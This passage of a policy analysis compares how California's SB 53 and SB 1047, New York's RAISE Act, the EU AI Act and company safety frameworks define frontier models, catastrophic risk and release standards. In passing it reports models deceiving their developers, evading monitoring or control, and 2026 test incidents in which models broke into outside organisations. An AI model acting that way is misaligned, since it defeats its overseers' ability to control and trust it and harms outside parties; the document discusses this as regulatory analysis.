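These are projections, and a shortage of chips, power or money could slow the trend. If they are roughly right, a model in 2030 could be a "frontier model" in law while using a two-thousandth of the compute of the largest model that year. An old model can in principle leave the class as the field advances under the EU's definition, but not under the state laws.

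Cheaper computing also brings new developers under the definition. At 10 cents for every 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $10 million, which a university consortium or a medium-sized firm could afford. The $500 million revenue test exempts most of them from the heavy duties, but they would still be frontier developers. Gluck notes that California's law has no exemption for universities, unlike New York's original act. The lack of an exemption hardly matters while a run costs $100 million, but it will matter more each year as the price falls.

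More efficient training will keep some capable models under the threshold. The committee's September analysis gave this as one reason for the Department of Technology's advisory role. As with the EU's threshold, raising it would exempt more of these models, while lowering it would cover more ordinary ones.

### Company size, capability, or compute

Critics of SB 53 objected to its use of company size. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as proof that a small company can build a powerful model, and cited the governor's panel, which had given the same example. The panel had also warned that size tests might cover large companies from other industries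 that were only experimenting with AI.

The panel's worry about other industries hardly applies to SB 53. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it also trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is expensive. The FRONTIER Act would exempt even that chain unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

The letter's DeepSeek example is a better objection, but it applies to the compute threshold rather than the revenue test. By most estimates, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with far less than 10^26 operations, so the definition would exclude R1 even without the revenue test. The committee's analysis of the bill listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0, although the bill almost certainly doesn't cover it. The statute defines the term by how much computation went into a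 model, whereas the ordinary meaning concerns what the model can do.

The trade groups' own interests also matter, because the duties put large companies at less of a competitive disadvantage if small rivals have them too. A test of "model risk" would also raise a problem the Chamber itself complained about in 2024, that of judging models before training, and the passages the committee quotes contain no method for measuring the risk in advance.

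Anthropic, which supported SB 53, defended the size test. It argued that the bill rightly focused on large companies building the most powerful systems, and that smaller companies were less likely to develop such models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. As one of those large companies, Anthropic was accepting duties that its smaller competitors would escape. It also wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, which suggests that compliance would cost them little.

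Another argument for defining the company, besides sparing start-ups, is that revenue is easy to audit. A company also can't avoid the definition by splitting its compute among several models once one of them has crossed the threshold, and the law can cover risk wherever it appears in the company's products. California's July draft worked this way. The enacted law still uses a company test to decide who has the heavy duties, but it doesn't apply those duties across the company's models.

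A capability test would come closest to measuring what worries legislators. It would include R1 if R1 were dangerous and exclude a harmless model trained with 10^27 operations. But a developer learns a model's capabilities only by training and testing it, and outsiders would have to trust its tests or run their own. The July draft's criteria for the attorney general (early determination, simplicity and outside verification) all favour compute and revenue over capability, although the committee said the attorney general could consider capability too.

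SB 53 uses capabilities at a later stage, by requiring large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This resembles the panel's idea of an easily applied filter followed by closer scrutiny, except that developers choose the thresholds for that scrutiny, and nobody examines models that the filter misses.

### What federal officials call these models

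The White House has also named categories of AI, but less precisely. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment. The order uses the term "covered frontier model" but left the threshold to be set later, whereas Biden's order had included a placeholder of 10^26 operations.

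Leaving out the number does less harm in a voluntary scheme, since no company risks a fine for guessing wrong. But officials can then decide case by case whose models they want to see, and a company that wants to volunteer, or to argue that it is too small to be asked, has no threshold to check itself against.

On 29 September 2026 another executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026, in *What's In A Name?*, that the order did not change the legal definition. A president can't amend a statute by order, so any law that defines "artificial intelligence" keeps its scope. The FRONTIER Act, for example, takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so a company would have the same duties under it whichever term the Commerce Department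 used.

The order does affect ordinary usage. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, but in federal documents the term now also covers systems such as spam filters. Many of the arguments for regulating frontier models are about the danger of building superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

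## How laws define a model that is safe to release (2023–2026)

The main American AI bills and the EU's AI Act set requirements that developers must meet before releasing covered models, but none of them defines a safe model. Instead, they prohibit releases that risk a specified harm, set a standard of care for the developer, or require the developer to write and follow a safety plan.

| What the developer must do | Wording | Where it appeared |
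|---|---|---|
| Rule out danger | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | SB 1047, early 2024 |
| Take care | "take reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | SB 1047, as passed |
| Avoid a named harm | No release that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | New York's RAISE Act, as passed |
| Follow its own plan | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | SB 53, California's law of 2025 |

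The last of these is the one that became law in California and, in similar form, in New York.

### SB 1047: from ruling out danger to taking care

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, first used a test that the Senate Judiciary Committee described as a "positive safety determination". A developer could make this determination if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or, allowing a margin for safety, might come close to having one. A later draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, called for the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" of the same thing. In August 2024 Senator Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

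Suppose a developer runs every test its competitors run, and a few more, finds nothing alarming and releases its model. A month later, someone uses the model to help a novice make a pathogen. The developer probably took reasonable care. Whether it had reasonable assurance is arguable, because it had good grounds for confidence but was wrong. It would have the most trouble showing that it had excluded the possibility of such misuse, because its tests did not cover what the user tried.

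Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the sponsors made the last change because models can behave unexpectedly, so nobody can foresee every harm, and because reasonable care is already the usual standard in American injury law. Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts have applied that test to doctors and drivers for generations, so a judge would not have had to invent a meaning for it.

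The older wording expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out. Some critics had nonetheless claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* relays a TechCrunch report that many of the August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the clearer standard of care among the bill's advantages, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

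The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave a court four things to consider in judging a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers would have raised or lowered the legal standard as leading companies tested more or less. If they had all cut back together, none would have looked careless by comparison. The bill limited this effect by calling the four factors relevant "but not conclusive", so a judge could still have found the whole industry careless.

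The bill also kept an outright ban on releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The ban depended on the risk itself, so a careful developer could in principle have broken it by misjudging its model. In practice, a court would probably have weighed much the same evidence for both rules.

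The August amendments also made the standard harder to enforce. By Calvin's account, a developer would pay civil penalties only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A company that skipped its tests without causing either would have paid nothing, although the attorney general could still have sought a court order against it. The maximum fine was 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model with $200 million of compute.

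### New York's ban on risky releases

New York's legislature passed a shorter ban in June 2025. According to Gluck, it barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of the same four types or by criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention. If a person used the model to cause the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

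Gluck's comparison calls this rule strict liability, which normally means responsibility without fault. The label doesn't fit well, since a developer would have broken the rule only if the risk was unreasonable. The rule was closer to the ban in California's SB 1047, which survived the bill's amendments but never became law.

New York dropped the ban during negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled for a text that was mostly California's but kept several provisions of the original. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed both the ban and a yearly outside audit.

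Hochul complained, in a remark quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the original act lacked specificity, and that is a fair description of its ban. The act didn't say how likely a disaster had to be before the risk of it became unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess before each release. But the same complaint applies to any rule of reasonable conduct, and legislators accept such rules elsewhere because they can't list every careless act in advance.

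The final act replaces the ban with a requirement that large frontier developers implement, publish and follow their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new state office with power to make detailed rules. That office may be able to specify what a good framework contains, but it presumably can't restore a ban that the legislature removed.

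### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 contains no ban and no duty of reasonable care. The closest it comes to such a duty is a finding at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A finding explains why the legislature acted, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. People harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but only after the harm has happened.

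The law's duties depend on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
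- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already public in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model against its developer. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable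 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both definitions changed over the summer of 2025. The final versions differ from those in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the July hearing.

| | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
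| Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to elicit deception | The same, if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

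Only the change to the casualty figure widened coverage. Two hypothetical cases show the effect of the other changes. In the first, a criminal gang uses a model to plan and write a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, with gang members directing each step. The July draft covered this because the model assisted, but the enacted definition does not, because people were in control. In the second, a model running unsupervised cheats a million people out of $2,000 each over a year, for a total of $2 billion. The July draft would have treated the frauds as one course of conduct. Under the enacted law, someone would have to argue that they were a single incident.

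The change on stolen weights is harder to defend. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so a report is most useful to the state before anyone uses the copy. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not require them to report it until someone is hurt.

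The incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, also fit the California definition poorly. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The companies would probably have had to report the incidents only if the models had deceived their developers to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

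SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people might be "material" to one developer and negligible to another. Each developer has to decide for itself what counts as material, and its decision goes into its framework.

### Deployment and a company's own use

Developers often use a model themselves for months before they sell it, to write software or run research. Whether a law covers that period depends on how the law defines deployment.

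SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company's public report on a new model is therefore due when outsiders get this kind of access, no matter how long its own staff have been using the model.

SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act took the opposite approach. SB 1047 applied its ban and its pre-release checks to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include both using a model and making it available to others. Under either text, a company would have had to conclude that the risk was reasonable before using a new model on its own code. New York's legislators removed this check on internal use when they dropped the ban.

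California covers internal use through separate duties on large frontier developers. Their frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

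In July the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. By September it required companies to send them to the state in confidence instead. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the changes that answered the bill's opponents. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because an account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help somebody repeat it. But secrecy leaves a state emergency office as the only outside reader of documents that few people outside the companies are trained to judge.

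### The developer's plan as the legal standard

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must address, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased weights, but it does not set the thresholds. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and has companies explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

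The law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* lists failure to do so among the violations that carry penalties of up to $1 million each, which only the attorney general can seek. An earlier draft of the law set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company in the top tier, with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

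Under SB 1047, a safety protocol would have been evidence of care, and a company with a weak protocol could have lost its case because of it. SB 53 holds a company only to its own framework, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection against empty claims, though it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Journalists, customers and employees can also read the framework and complain that it is weak.

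A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The law does not define a material modification (DLA Piper, 2025), and it does not require advance notice. A company could raise a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under the new threshold on the fifth and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. Its report on the model would have to summarise the risk assessment, but readers might not yet know that the test had changed.

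No official approves the justification. SB 1047 also gave developers 30 days to publish a changed protocol, and it did not require them to give reasons. But its duty of care and its ban would have stayed the same however a developer changed its protocol.

### Europe's acceptance criteria

The EU also lets developers write their own criteria, but it sets more requirements for the document that contains them. The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but does not define how much risk is acceptable. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the procedure. Providers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

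A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. For each risk, it normally defines a series of tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so that the signatory has decided in advance what it will do if a later version reaches that tier. It then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something.

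The signatory also promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must address them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. So the code bans releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but the company sets the standard for what is acceptable. Because the promise covers using the model, it also applies before release, a period that California's definition of deployment leaves out.

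California's law requires a developer to describe its thresholds, while the European code requires signatories to explain why a model below their thresholds is acceptable, and the AI Office can question that explanation. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. This makes it harder to quietly change a threshold just before a launch, although the code does not require the AI Office to approve the change.

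### Two companies change their thresholds

Company frameworks are older than the laws that now rely on them. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2023, and both have since changed the conditions under which they may release a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a trial version in December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version kept only two levels, high and critical, and rated the model's capability separately from its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model with high capability if it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk area.

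The 2025 text added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. Even with those conditions, OpenAI's threshold would depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The first version, of September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer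 require protection against sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

Some of these changes are sensible corrections. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, and a company that finds an early commitment unworkable is better off saying so than ignoring it. The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to excuse, because it removed a requirement just before the requirement would first have applied.

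Anthropic released version 3.0 after SB 53 took effect, so it was the kind of change the law's 30-day rule is meant for. The rule ensures that the public learns the reasons for a change, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping a commitment.

### "Safety component" in the EU's 2026 amendment

The AI Act's rules on products define the term "safety component". An AI system counts as high-risk, and has to meet detailed requirements, if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment. In July 2026 the EU changed the definition through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus.

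| | Original Act, 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | A component that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property | The same |
| Meaning of "safety function" | Not defined | The provider means the component "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or property |
| Express exclusions | None | Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control |
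| Exception to the exclusions | None | Any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety still qualifies |

The stated reason, in the regulation's seventh recital, is that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and that the definition risked classing more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. The recital also states that the provider determines a system's intended purpose.

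A lift with three AI systems shows how the new text works. The first stops the doors closing on a passenger, which is clearly a safety function. The second assigns cars to calls to shorten waits, and the amendment excludes it because its purpose is service efficiency. The third adjusts the motor to save energy. It would also be excluded, but if a fault could make the car run too fast, the exception brings it back into the class.

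The amendment excludes less than its list of exclusions suggests, because a system whose failure can hurt someone remains a safety component whatever the provider calls it. It mostly removes systems that had only a weak claim to be included before. It does make it harder for regulators to argue that a product works as a safety device in practice when its maker sells it as something else. The new exclusions and the exception apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

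The same regulation contains a true release ban, which prohibits putting an AI system on the market if it is meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

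This looks much like the standard that New York gave up, in that it attaches the vague word "reasonable" to a named harm. It is easier to apply to images because an inspector covered by the legal exceptions for such tests can type in requests and see what comes out. Nobody can test as directly whether a model would help someone kill 50 people. Evaluators have to infer it from questions and partial exercises, and they disagree about what the results mean.

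### Who should write the standard, and who should check it

That difficulty is the main argument for leaving the standard to developers. Brookings noted in 2024 that evaluators struggle to draw out everything a large language model can do, and that the best methods were still developing. SB 1047's drafters first asked developers to specify their tests before training, then moved the requirement to the point of release because, as Calvin explained, testing is iterative and developers might not know in advance which tests they would need.

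Amodei praised the bill for requiring every company to have a safety protocol "whose details are up to them" and to be honest about it. His company already followed such a rule, so he had an interest in it. But a legislature that wrote detailed tests into a statute in 2024 would probably have had to rewrite them by now.

The EU's experience with high-risk systems supports this argument. The Act relied on technical standards from European standards bodies, but the standards were late, so for a time the law contained duties with no agreed way to meet them. The 2026 regulation cites the delay as one reason for its changes. According to the European Parliament, the new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

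Supporters of SB 53 present its approach as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a path that starts with structured transparency and gathers the evidence later rules will need. The July committee analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma governments face. Measures based on thin evidence may be useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for the danger.

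*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the same division of labour. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The paper also concedes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some members of its writing group have since moved to Anthropic and to the Office of Emergency Services, so the paper comes from people close to both the companies and the government.

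If developers write the standard, verification has to provide the assurance that a legal standard otherwise would, but legislators have repeatedly removed verification requirements. SB 1047 as passed would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, earlier than the 2028 start proposed in the Assembly committee's *SB 1047* analysis. In July 2025 the same committee added audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but they were removed by September. New York's audit requirement was removed in the March 2026 amendments.

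Illinois is the exception, and the yearly independent audits in its law begin in 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported when the governor signed it. Their value will depend on what the auditors measure. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework can find that the company skipped a promised test, but can't object that the test was too easy. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with the bill's requirements, including reasonable care, so they could have criticised a company's protocol as well as its failure to follow it.

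Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could give auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write alone. But internal controls are usually procedures, such as who approves a decision and who may overrule that person, and a company can follow good procedures and still set the level of risk it accepts for release too high.
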